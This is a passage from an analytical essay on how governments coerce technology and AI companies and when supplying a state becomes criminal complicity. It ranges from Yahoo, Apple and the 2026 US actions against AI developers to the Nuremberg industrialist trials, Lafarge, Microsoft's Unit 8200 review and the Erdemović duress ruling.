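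The companies could not have relied on this immunity when they agreed to help, because it did not yet exist. But it gave later companies reason to expect Congress to rescue them if they cooperated. It covered only civil claims, so it would not have stopped a prosecution. It also did nothing for a company that had refused and lost business as a result.

### Yahoo, Qwest and Apple

Yahoo's case shows how quickly a court can make refusal unaffordable. In 2007 Congress allowed the government to demand the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. Yahoo refused, arguing that the demands violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. The secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance ruled against it in April 2008 and would not suspend the order during an appeal. The government then asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week.

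The first week would have cost Yahoo $1.75 million. After four weeks the total would have been about $26 million, and after twelve weeks about $7.2 billion, roughly Yahoo's entire revenue for 2008. Yahoo had a hearing before it handed anything over, but it had to begin complying in May, and the appeal court did not decide whether the order was lawful until August, when Yahoo lost.

The appeal court published a censored opinion in January 2009 that left out Yahoo's name, and the threatened fines became public only in September 2014. Unlike Anthropic in 2026, Yahoo could not ask its customers for support while it was deciding what to do.

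The evidence is mixed on whether the government punished Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, for refusing to cooperate, partly because two requests are involved. People often cite the case as proof that the government punishes refusal. After September 2001 the NSA asked Qwest for its customers' call records. According to his lawyer's 2006 statement, the chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, asked whether the agency had a court order and refused when it would not get one. Nobody has shown that the government punished Qwest for this refusal.

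Nacchio claimed that the NSA retaliated after he refused an earlier request. He said he met with the agency in February 2001 and turned down a proposal he thought was illegal, and that it then withheld contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He made this claim while defending himself against insider trading charges. Prosecutors said he had sold about $52 million of Qwest shares because he knew the company would miss its targets. Nacchio replied that he had been optimistic because he expected secret government work.

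A jury convicted him in 2007 on 19 counts, and a judge sentenced him to six years, later reduced to 70 months. The jury did not hear the classified evidence behind his story. He had an obvious motive to invent or exaggerate the retaliation, and many telephone companies missed their targets in 2001 without offending the NSA. But the documents that might have settled the question remained largely secret, so his claim has been neither proved nor disproved.

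Apple had a much easier time in 2016. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI wanted to search a locked iPhone one of the attackers had used. On 16 February a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limit on passcode guesses. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. Apple refused publicly and challenged the order.

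Apple estimated that the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks to write. Its main objection was that the order forced it to create something dangerous to all its customers, and that other investigators would soon want the same thing. The Justice Department dropped the case on 28 March because an outside firm had unlocked the phone, so Apple never wrote the software and paid no fine.

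No appeal court therefore decided whether the government was right. In a separate case in Brooklyn, a magistrate judge had rejected a similar request, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Rozenshtein considers these cases the closest comparison for forced retraining, though he notes that the Defense Production Act would give the government a stronger basis than the All Writs Act did.

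These companies fared differently mainly because they faced different legal procedures. Apple contested the FBI's request in open court and was not penalised while it argued, whereas Yahoo had to argue in secret with fines about to begin. Apple also benefited because the FBI found another way into the phone. A government that wants a particular AI model may not have an alternative.

### Secret notices in Britain

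Britain can order a company to build or keep a technical means of access to its users' data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary issues a technical capability notice, which a senior judge serving as a commissioner must approve. The notice ensures that the company will be able to obey a warrant, for example by removing encryption. Reading a message still requires a separate warrant.

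The company may not reveal that it has received a notice unless the Home Secretary permits it. It can ask the Home Secretary to review the notice, but since a 2024 amendment it may not make changes during the review that would reduce the authorities' existing access. It can also take the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialised court that often sits in private. If it refuses to comply, the government can ask an ordinary court for an injunction.

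Newspapers reported that the Home Office gave Apple such a notice in January 2025. It reportedly demanded access to data that customers anywhere in the world had protected with Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that encrypts backups so that Apple cannot read them.

Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain on 21 February and also challenged the government in the tribunal. It did not build the access, but it did not openly defy the notice either. In April the tribunal rejected the Home Office's request to keep even the existence of the case secret. American politicians also objected to the demand, and in August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The following month the Home Office reportedly issued a second notice, this time limited to British users.

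Apple's case shows AI developers a middle option between obeying a government and defying it, which is to withdraw the product from that country. The company then loses sales there or, as in Apple's case, leaves its customers less secure. Withdrawal is less useful against a company's own government, which can act against the company's offices and staff.

A British notice is also narrower than an order under the Defense Production Act. It concerns access to communications and data, so the Home Office could not use one to make a developer supply a targeting system. But the British law defines a telecommunications operator broadly, and the definition might well include a company whose chatbot stores millions of private conversations.

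### The duty to assist in China

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the broadest of these laws. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for the help they need. The law does not list the kinds of help, so it could cover a request for model weights or a custom system.

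The stated penalties are fairly mild. Under Article 28, someone who obstructs intelligence work can receive a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecutors can bring charges if the obstruction is also a crime. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds fines of up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for companies that refuse to give data to the police or security services.

There is no well-documented public case of a Chinese technology company that refused an intelligence request and suffered for it. This could mean that companies do not refuse, that the agencies seldom need to ask formally, or that both sides keep quiet as the law requires. Huawei, the telecommunications company, has said that it never received a request to spy on customers and would refuse one, but outsiders cannot check this.

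Enforcement in related areas is better documented. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The Chinese industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Didi, a ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York in June 2021 despite Chinese regulators' concerns about its data. The regulators removed its app from Chinese app stores within days, and in July 2022 fined the company about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion.

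Neither company had refused to help the intelligence services, but a Chinese developer deciding how to respond to a request from them would surely remember Didi's fine. Regulators have little need for Article 28 when they can impose a fine 16,000 times the maximum under the Data Security Law for withholding data.

In an older case, Yahoo explicitly pleaded coercion. In 2004 its Chinese business gave the police information that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a government censorship instruction abroad. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo told the US Congress that its local employees could have faced criminal charges and imprisonment if they had refused. The danger was plausible, and the employees who faced it had not set the company's policy. But Yahoo had chosen to keep user data in a country where the police could demand it.

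### Orders and requests to stop

The US government has recently put more effort into restricting AI developers than into compelling them to build. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, presumably because it could not quickly check their nationalities, and restored them after the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. The Congressional Research Service notes complaints that the process was opaque.

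Export controls are a powerful way to enforce a halt. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than the penalty for defying the Defense Production Act. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a government agency in court, though a company can still claim that a decision violated the Constitution.

The NSA took a less formal approach to encryption research. Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked them to pause, and that it is unclear whether they all did.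 One reason for the request was officials' fear that China would steal the work. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further research limited to a small team that coordinated with it.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models, but they did not announce a pause. Two days later, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) still described limits as something the agency was considering.

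The NSA has a history of such requests. In the late 1970s it worried about academic cryptographers, and the government briefly imposed a secrecy order on one professor's patent application. In 1981 a committee of academics agreed to a system in which researchers could choose to send papers to the agency before publishing them. Many did, and the agency had no power to punish those who did not.

On the public evidence, complying with the 2026 request was also voluntary. The companies had raised the matter themselves, no official is known to have threatened them, and the White House publicised their statement approvingly. But a company might not treat a request from this government as optional. The administration had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and taken two of its models off the market in June. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than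 the public knew and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several", which gives a developer that needs the agency's goodwill for its next release a strong reason to agree.

If the companies refused to stop, it is not obvious which law would make them. The Defense Production Act is mainly for getting things made. An export restriction on the findings could work indirectly, by barring the companies' foreign employees from the research.

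### Severity, secrecy and the chance to object

The table ranks these measures by the worst loss each could cause, treating a person's loss of liberty as worse than a company's loss of money. It includes the designation that came after Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's terms.

| Measure | Worst consequence | Can the company object before complying? | Is it secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export restriction | 20 years in prison, $1 million fine | With difficulty; most ordinary court review is unavailable | Sometimes |
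| Chinese intelligence request | 15 days' detention, or prosecution for a related crime | No documented case | Yes |
| Defense Production Act order | One year in prison, $10,000 fine | Yes, but it risks prosecution while it refuses | Usually not |
| US surveillance order (Yahoo) | Fines that double every week | Yes, but Yahoo had to comply during its appeal | Yes |
| Supply-chain risk designation | Loss of government work and perhaps of other customers | It can sue, but the exclusion may already be in force | No |
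| British technical capability notice | Injunction, then penalties for contempt | Yes, by asking for a review or going to the tribunal | Yes |
| All Writs Act order (Apple) | Penalties for contempt | Yes | Usually not |
| Informal request to pause | None stated | There is no order to challenge | Often |

China is the hardest to rank. Its written penalties would put it lower, but a company there cannot count on an independent court to limit the authorities to those penalties. The ranking also depends on what the law allows, which can differ from what officials do. No executive of a major AI developer has yet received any of the prison terms in the table for refusing a government's demand, whereas the designation led customers to leave Anthropic within weeks.

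Secrecy affects a company's position more than the size of most fines does. Apple and Anthropic gained support by explaining themselves to customers, employees and politicians, while Yahoo, which was bound to secrecy, had to argue alone. A secret order also makes a later plea of coercion hard to judge, because a company under real pressure may be forbidden to prove it, while one that helped willingly can hint at threats that nobody can check.

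## When supplying a state is a crime

A defendant who pleads coercion admits the act and asks to be excused, so the plea matters only if the act was a crime. The directors of IG Farben and Krupp never had to show that anyone had forced them to make fuel, rubber and guns for Hitler's wars, because the tribunals found no crime in that work. Much of what a government might demand from an AI developer would not be a crime either.

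### Arming an aggressor

The prosecutors charged directors of both firms with planning and waging aggressive war, which the main Nuremberg tribunal had called the "supreme international crime". That tribunal had made the charge difficult to prove. It acquitted Hjalmar Schacht, a central figure in Germany's rearmament, ruling that rearming was a crime only if it was part of a plan for aggressive war. It also acquitted Albert Speer of waging aggressive war, although he ran arms production. The Krupp judges reasoned that if Speer was not guilty, their defendants could not be.

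The Farben judges first asked what the directors had known. Hitler had revealed his plans at four secret meetings between November 1937 and November 1939, and even Carl Krauch, the director with the most important government post, ranked far below the people who attended. The prosecution argued that the directors must have recognised the plans from the scale of rearmament. The judges replied that none of the defendants was a military expert, and that none knew how far rearmament had gone overall or how strong Germany's neighbours were. As the United Nations War Crimes Commission reports, they also pointed out that foreign statesmen had believed Hitler enough to sign agreements with him.

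This is more convincing for an ordinary sales director than for Krauch, who helped plan chemical production for the rearmament programme. But suspecting that a government may start a war is different from knowing that it has decided to, and the prosecution had to prove knowledge beyond reasonable doubt.

Once the war had begun, the directors could hardly claim not to know about it, so for this period the judges relied on rank. They held that only people who made policy could be guilty of waging aggressive war, and that the Farben directors had been "followers and not leaders". If helping the war effort were enough, they reasoned, a farmer who grew more food or a housewife who saved fat for munitions would also be guilty. They also refused to make a citizen decide in the middle of a war whether his own government was the aggressor, since a wrong guess could make him either a criminal or a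 traitor.

The housewife is a poor comparison for a combine that supplied an army's rubber. A court could have drawn a line between small contributions and ones that a war depended on. Still, an advantage of the judges' line is that a manager can know in advance which side he is on.

The Krupp prosecutors went further and argued that the firm had formed its own conspiracy in 1919, when Gustav Krupp decided to keep his skilled armaments workers together, despite the Treaty of Versailles, until some future government wanted weapons again. Judge Anderson agreed in a separate opinion, printed in *The Krupp Trial*, that Gustav had done this and had deceived the Allied inspectors. He called the deception morally indefensible, but did not think that breaking the treaty's disarmament terms was a crime in itself. He thought a criminal conspiracy required a concrete plan for war, and he saw Gustav's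 decision as a calculated business risk. When the firm resumed making arms, it set prices that recovered its earlier losses and also sought foreign governments as customers.

The prosecutors had conceded that making weapons was "no more inherently unlawful" than soldiering or diplomacy. Anderson quoted this and agreed.

The acquittals left industrialists open to the charge. The Krupp tribunal expressly declined to say that they could never be guilty. Judge Wilkins joined the acquittals only because of "a very slight doubt" about how much influence these defendants had had under Gustav, and he wrote in his memoirs that the ruling would have been "quite different" if Gustav or the firm had been on trial (Lustig quotes both remarks). In June 1948, a French tribunal convicted the steel industrialist Hermann Röchling of waging aggressive war. An appeal court reversed that conviction the following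 January but lengthened his sentence for his other crimes.

Today it would be even harder to charge a supplier with aggression. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, limits the crime to people able to control or direct a state's political or military action. An AI executive would very rarely fit that description.

### Two objections to the acquittals

Lustig objects to the idea that only policymakers can be responsible for a war. The judges assumed that the state controlled everything, so they looked for the decision to go to war only among Hitler's closest associates. In Franz Neumann's account, industry held its own power alongside the government, the party and the army. Lustig thinks courts should examine how power was actually divided before deciding who was a follower, but does not want them to convict people on the basis of Neumann's model.

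The prosecutors did not help their case by opening the Farben trial with charts of banks and factories on five continents, as if it were an antitrust suit. The judges were impatient by the third day. Emanuel Minskoff, one of the prosecution lawyers, had wanted to start with slavery and mass murder because he thought the judges could not otherwise believe that men like the defendants were capable of aggressive war.

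Lustig's criticism is historically sound, but it would not necessarily have changed the verdicts. A chemical company can have real power over economic policy without having any say in whether to invade Poland. Lustig also cites Hayes, who found little evidence that Farben had sought or encouraged Hitler's conquests.

Baars (2013), in *Capitalism's Victor's Justice?*, gives a political explanation. In 1945 American leaders partly blamed the war on German industrialists who wanted markets and resources. By July 1947, a month before the Farben trial opened, official American policy was that Europe's recovery needed a productive Germany. Baars argues that the judges became conciliatory as a result and accepted the directors' claims of ignorance too readily. The trials could also reassure American manufacturers that they might supply future wars, including the Korean War, without being prosecuted.

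The Cold War explains the early releases from prison better than it explains these acquittals. The main tribunal, which included a Soviet judge, had set the demanding standard in October 1946. He dissented from Schacht's acquittal, but not from the decision to clear Speer of waging aggressive war. The Korean War began two years after the Farben and Krupp judgments, so the judges cannot have had it in mind. They also convicted directors of plunder and forced labour in the same judgments, which is hard to explain if they simply wanted to protect industry.

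### Zyklon B

Judges were much less forgiving of suppliers who knew their product was being used in a specific atrocity. The SS used Zyklon B, a pesticide that gave off hydrogen cyanide, in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. An American and a British court each tried people connected with its sale.

IG Farben owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, the company that marketed the gas, and five of Degesch's eleven board members sat on Farben's managing board. The Farben judges found convincing proof that Degesch had supplied the SS with large quantities of the gas and that the SS had killed people with it. They acquitted the Farben directors because the evidence did not show that the three defendants on Degesch's board, Wilhelm Mann, Heinrich Hörlein and Carl Wurster, had much influence over its management or any significant knowledge of what the SS was doing with the gas. Large orders from concentration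 camps did not prove knowledge either, because the overcrowded and filthy camps really needed insecticide.

Gerhard Peters, who managed Degesch, did find out. He testified that an SS man told him about the extermination programme in the summer of 1943, after swearing him to secrecy on pain of death. Peters insisted that he had kept the secret and that the defendants knew nothing. He was not a neutral witness, since German courts later tried him over his own part in the deliveries and convicted him before acquitting him in 1955. But the prosecution had no better evidence of what the directors knew.

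Bruno Tesch's case had ended very differently in Hamburg in March 1946. Tesch owned Tesch & Stabenow, which distributed Zyklon B east of the Elbe and trained people to use it. A British military court tried him for supplying gas used to kill Allied nationals, "well knowing" that it would be used that way. The prosecution had to prove that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for.

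Only the last point was seriously in doubt. A former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, said he had read a business trip report in which Tesch described advising officials on how to kill Jews with the gas in a closed room. Sehm had burned his note of it, but a friend confirmed that Sehm had told him about it at the time. A secretary testified that Tesch had told her in 1942 that the gas was being used on human beings. Tesch denied everything. The court sentenced him and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death, and the British hanged both men that May.

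The third defendant was Joachim Drosihn, a technician. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said that even if Drosihn had known about the killings, he could not be guilty unless he had been in a position to influence or prevent the deliveries. The court acquitted him.

The verdicts are compatible in law, because both courts treated knowledge as decisive. The courts differed more in how willing they were to infer it. There was little direct evidence against Weinbacher, but he ran the firm while Tesch travelled and could read the reports of those trips. The British court evidently thought this was enough. The Farben judges would not infer the same of men who attended board meetings of a company they did not run. It is sensible to distinguish between running a company and attending its board meetings, but the British court gave no reasons, so nobody can say how much weight it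 put on Weinbacher's position.

Farben also supplied typhus drugs to SS doctors, who deliberately infected camp inmates and tested the drugs on them. Many of the inmates died. The tribunal acquitted the three directors concerned, finding that Farben had stopped sending the drugs as soon as it suspected what the doctors were doing.

### How much help, and in what state of mind

Modern law calls this kind of supply aiding and abetting. In the 1998 case of Anto Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined it as practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the crime. Help can meet this test even if the crime would have happened without it, so a supplier cannot escape liability simply by showing that a competitor would have taken the order. The judges also held that the helper must know he is assisting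 a crime but need not want it to happen.

The Yugoslav tribunal briefly adopted a rule much more favourable to suppliers. In February 2013 its appeal judges acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, who had sent weapons and officers to the Bosnian Serb forces. They said aid had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes, and his had gone to forces that were also fighting an ordinary war. Seven months later the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected this requirement and upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had armed rebels in Sierra Leone. The Yugoslav tribunal abandoned the requirement in January 2014.

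Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute instead covers a person who assists a crime, including by providing the means, "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Suppose a company that cares only about the money sells a surveillance system to a police force, knowing that the police will use it to find dissidents and torture them. The manager who approved the sale would be guilty under the knowledge test, but under the purpose test he could argue that he did not care whether the police caught anyone.

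The argument for requiring purpose is that almost every supplier of a common product knows that some customers will misuse it. An American tribunal at Nuremberg had a similar concern in 1949, when it acquitted the banker Karl Rasche over loans to SS businesses. Rasche knew how the SS would use the money, but the judges compared lending money to selling any other commodity and would not call it a crime. An AI developer would like a general-purpose model to be treated as a commodity too.

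However, a strict purpose test would excuse some very guilty people. Tesch sold gas to make a profit, and the prosecution did not have to show that he wanted anyone to die. The requirement of a substantial effect already protects many ordinary suppliers, because a company that provides a ministry's electricity, for example, contributes little to any particular crime. Judges at the International Criminal Court have said that the helper need not share the main offender's intent, although he must mean to facilitate the offence. A court might infer that aim from years of deliveries by someone who knew exactly what they were for.

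Prosecutors could also use Article 25(3)(d), which covers someone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose. It is enough that he knows the group intends to commit the crime, so they could charge a supplier who had no criminal aim of his own if they could prove the group's plan and his knowledge of it. The court can try only individuals, so the defendant would be an executive or an engineer rather than the company.

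### Lafarge, Lundin and Cisco

National courts are now applying these ideas to companies, but none of the three best-known cases has produced a conviction for complicity in an international crime. The case against the French cement maker Lafarge has come closest. Lafarge kept a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Le cimentier Lafarge reconnu coupable de financement du terrorisme en Syrie* reports that the company paid armed groups and intermediaries nearly €5.6 million through a subsidiary. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge of financing terrorism, fined it €1.125 million and sentenced its former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison. His lawyer said he would appeal.

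Christian Herrault, who oversaw the Syrian business, was sentenced to five years. According to the ruling quoted in *War and business* (2026), he led negotiations with Islamic State for a "profitable agreement" for the factory. A company negotiating for profit cannot easily claim that armed men left it no choice. The court also dismissed one justification as a "fallacious pretext" for decisions made in Lafarge's financial interest, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *An unprecedented verdict*.

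A separate French investigation into whether Lafarge was complicit in crimes against humanity is still open. In 2021, France's highest criminal court ruled on that charge that a company could be an accomplice without sharing Islamic State's aims. Paying millions to an organisation whose purpose the company knew to be purely criminal was enough, even if the company was only trying to stay in business. This is close to a pure knowledge test, but a government is not a purely criminal organisation, so the ruling would help less against a firm that supplies an army or a police force.

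The Swedish case is closer to that situation. Prosecutors in Stockholm accuse Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter, former executives of Lundin Oil, of complicity in war crimes during Sudan's second civil war. *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs* reports that the two men allegedly asked the Sudanese government to make its army responsible for security at an oil exploration field. Aerial bombing and the killing of civilians followed. If the prosecutors are right, the executives took a form of initiative by asking the state to act, rather than giving in to it.

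The defendants deny the charges. According to *War and oil*, Schneiter's lawyers portrayed him as a technical expert whose decisions had no proven direct link to the crimes. In their closing arguments in March 2026, the prosecutors maintained that they had met their burden of proof (Civil Rights Defenders' *Report 76* (2026)). Hearings ended on 28 May. The court had planned to give judgment on 3 December but postponed it to 17 February 2027 because it needed more time to write it (Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026)).

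In the American case, members of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned by the Chinese government, sued Cisco and some of its executives. They alleged that the company had developed surveillance technology that let the government identify and arrest them, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) recounts. A federal appeals court had allowed much of the case to continue in 2023, holding that knowing assistance was enough for liability.

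The Supreme Court ended it on 23 June 2026, holding by six votes to three that courts may not create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over violations of international law. The Court also held, by eight to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting (FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* (2026)).

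American AI developers therefore have much less to fear from lawsuits by foreign victims in US courts. But the ruling decided who may sue, and did not make it lawful to help a government torture people. American prosecutors can still charge someone who aids a war crime or torture, though they have rarely done so, and foreign courts need not follow the Supreme Court.

### What a developer can see and stop

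How much a developer knows about and controls the use of its AI model depends a great deal on where the model runs. When the developer hosts the model, requests pass through its servers, so it can keep records, use classifiers to look for forbidden uses, and cut off a customer. When the model runs on a classified government network, as Claude did at the US Defense Department, the developer may see nothing directly, and it loses nearly all control once it has handed over the weights.

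| Where the model runs | What the developer can learn | What it can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Requests and answers, if it keeps and reviews them | Block requests, change the model or close the account |
| A classified government network | Mainly what the customer or the developer's cleared staff report | Withhold new versions and technical support |
| The customer's servers, using transferred weights | Very little | Refuse further help |

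Hosting a model exposes a developer to more legal risk than handing over the weights, because every day of service is a new act of assistance. Once the developer has good evidence of a crime, it cannot rely on having signed the contract innocently. If it hands over the weights, a court would look mainly at what its managers knew on the day they did so. If a developer transferred a model for translating documents and learned two years later that an army was using it to select civilians for killing, it would have a strong defence for the transfer, but not for any update it sent after learning this.

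The law partly removes developers' apparent incentive to know as little as possible by treating wilful blindness, or deliberate ignorance, as knowledge. In the United States, this applies to a person who believes that a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The Rome Statute defines knowledge more narrowly, as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. Using a classified network does not by itself suggest wilful blindness, because governments have good reasons to keep military data secret. It would be much more damaging if a manager had sent an email proposing to hand over the weights so that nobody at the company would find out how the customer used them.

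Control also gives a developer more ways to prevent harm, so reducing it just to lower the legal risk would be bad for potential victims. The judge advocate advised that Drosihn could be guilty only if he had been in a position to influence or prevent the deliveries. A chief executive who gives up that power, knowing what the customer intends, should not expect the same rule to protect him.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

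Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how a host can gain knowledge without reading its customer's data. In May 2025 the company said a review had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was keeping a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, much of it in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told the reporters the calls had helped identify bombing targets.

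Microsoft ordered a new review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had promised not to read customers' content, so the reviewers used its own business records, such as accounts and emails. The company then disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for the unit because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli defence ministry.

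Microsoft could act because the data and services were on its own machines, but its control was limited. It learned what it needed to know from the August article, which also gave Unit 8200 seven weeks' notice before Microsoft acted. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the archive out of the Dutch data centre within days of the article, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

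No court has found that Microsoft assisted a crime. Mass surveillance is not on the Rome Statute's list of crimes, so a prosecutor would have to connect the stored calls to a listed crime, such as a deliberate attack on civilians, and then show that the storage made a substantial difference and that a particular person at Microsoft knew. If the company had carried on unchanged after September, its executives would have found it much harder to deny knowledge. Stopping made Microsoft's position more like Farben's when Farben cut off the SS doctors' drugs, but it does not settle what anyone at Microsoft knew before August.

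### The Albanese report

Francesca Albanese, the United Nations special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, thinks many more companies should stop supplying Israel. In *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, presented in July 2025, she accused dozens of firms of sustaining Israel's occupation and profiting from what she called a genocide in Gaza. Her examples include weapons, bulldozers, and the cloud and AI services of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. She asked the International Criminal Court and national prosecutors to investigate executives, and said the trials of the German industrialists had laid the groundwork for holding such people responsible.

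Israel rejected the report as legally groundless and defamatory. The United States imposed sanctions on Albanese on 9 July, accusing her of sending threatening letters to American companies and urging the court to prosecute their executives. Special rapporteurs are independent experts, and neither their conclusions nor a government's sanctions decide whether anyone has committed a crime. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide. Israel denies this, and the International Court of Justice has yet to rule on the question.

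A more specific legal objection is that Albanese's report moves between two standards. Under the United Nations' guiding principles on business, a company should avoid contributing to human rights abuses and should use its influence to prevent them. A firm can fall short of this without any of its managers committing a crime. Under criminal law, a prosecutor has to identify a person, show how he contributed to a particular crime, and prove what he knew or intended. The report is mostly about companies, so it is better at showing which relationships deserve investigation than who is guilty.

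She is right that the industrialists' trials established that a businessman can be guilty under international law. They support her much less on ordinary supply, because the tribunals acquitted every Farben and Krupp director of aggressive war and every Farben director over Zyklon B. The Tesch case is a better precedent for prosecuting a supplier, but a prosecutor relying on it would need evidence as specific as the travel report Sehm said he had read.

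## Which threats excuse under later law

Later courts and treaty drafters have mostly agreed with the Flick and Farben judges that coercion can be a complete defence, leading to acquittal, but they have defined coercion more narrowly. Under the Rome Statute, a director who helped a state commit a crime would have to show that he faced death or serious injury. The leading modern case involves a soldier who shot about seventy people because, he said, his own side would otherwise have shot him.

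### The first commentary

The United Nations War Crimes Commission compared the three industrialist cases in 1949 and found a different test in each: a clear and present danger in Flick, moral choice in Farben and *Wharton*'s conditions in Krupp. When it later summed up the war crimes trials as a whole, it chose a test close to the one in Krupp but required the danger to be immediate.

The word "immediate" would have been a problem for the industrialists' defence. The Farben and Krupp prosecutors had cited American decisions under which neither a threat of future injury nor a threat from someone a mile away at the time of the crime was enough. The judges who tried the leaders of the SS killing squads were a little more flexible. They required a threat to be "imminent, real and inevitable", but allowed it to be less imminent than a loaded pistol at the man's head, without saying how much less.

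These judges used a different test for superior orders. A defendant who relied on an order alone had to show "an excusable ignorance" that it was illegal. If he knew it was illegal, only a threat could excuse him. The Rome Statute draws much the same distinction.

Several defendants claimed both that killing Jews had protected Germany and that they had killed only under duress. In a passage reproduced in Thompson's *The Defense of Necessity* (2007), the judges accepted that a defendant may plead both but thought each plea weakened the other. Wilmowsky's defence of Krupp had the same weakness, because it combined a claim of loyalty to the state with a claim of coercion.

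### A firing squad near Srebrenica

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica and murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys. *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1997), a judgment of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), describes one of the massacres. On 16 July Erdemović, a low-ranking soldier aged 23, went with seven others from his unit to a farm near the village of Pilica. He said they learned only on arrival that they were to shoot busloads of prisoners.

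Erdemović testified that he refused at once and was told to stand in line with the victims and give someone else his rifle. He had a wife and a baby son. The shooting lasted from about ten in the morning until three in the afternoon and killed about 1,200 people, and he thought he had killed about seventy of them.

A lieutenant colonel then ordered the men to kill another 500 prisoners, who were in a public building in Pilica. Erdemović said he refused this order too, and avoided taking part because three comrades supported him. If his account is true, the danger of refusing depended heavily on who else refused. That is a good reason for a court to look at each act separately, as the Flick judges did when they excused Steinbrinck over forced labour but not over his support for the SS.

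Erdemović pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity but told the judges he would have died if he had refused. They sentenced him to ten years. They did not accept duress even as a reason for leniency, because only his own testimony supported it.

On 7 October 1997 five appeal judges decided that Drazen Erdemović had not understood the charge and should plead again. ICTY's *The Appeals Chamber rules that Drazen Erdemovic should enter a new plea* (1997) announced that they had also held that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people. According to IWPR, which reports on war crimes trials, Gabrielle McDonald, Lal Chand Vohrah and Haopei Li formed the majority on duress, and Antonio Cassese and Ninian Stephen dissented. Erdemović then pleaded guilty to a war crime. In March 1998 a new panel accepted that he had faced a real risk of death and reduced his sentence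 to five years.

### Why the majority refused the defence

McDonald and Vohrah explained their vote in a joint opinion, published by ICTY (1997). They first looked for a rule in the war crimes cases of the 1940s and found none. The killing-squads judgment was the only post-war military tribunal decision they counted in favour of the defence. They gave it little weight because its judges had cited no authority, and because American courts had held since the 1890s that duress does not excuse murder.

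McDonald and Vohrah called the sentence about "moral choice" in the main Nuremberg judgment "unelaborated" and said that it contributed nothing significant on the issue they were discussing, the killing of innocent people. The Farben majority had built a complete defence for company directors on that sentence. McDonald and Vohrah did not rule out using it in a forced labour case, but they were right that it explains very little.

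The two judges then surveyed the law of nearly thirty countries. Most of the European and Latin American codes they read allowed duress as a defence to any crime, at least on paper, whereas common law countries usually excluded murder. The only principle they found in every country was that a person who acts under duress is less blameworthy. A court can recognise this by shortening his sentence, and in some cases by not punishing him at all.

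Since existing law did not settle the question, the judges decided it on policy. They thought the law of war should protect the weak by giving soldiers a clear rule, and that soldiers accept a risk of death when they take the job. They denied that the rule demanded heroism, because a judge can be lenient to someone who gave in to a threat.

### Cassese's answer

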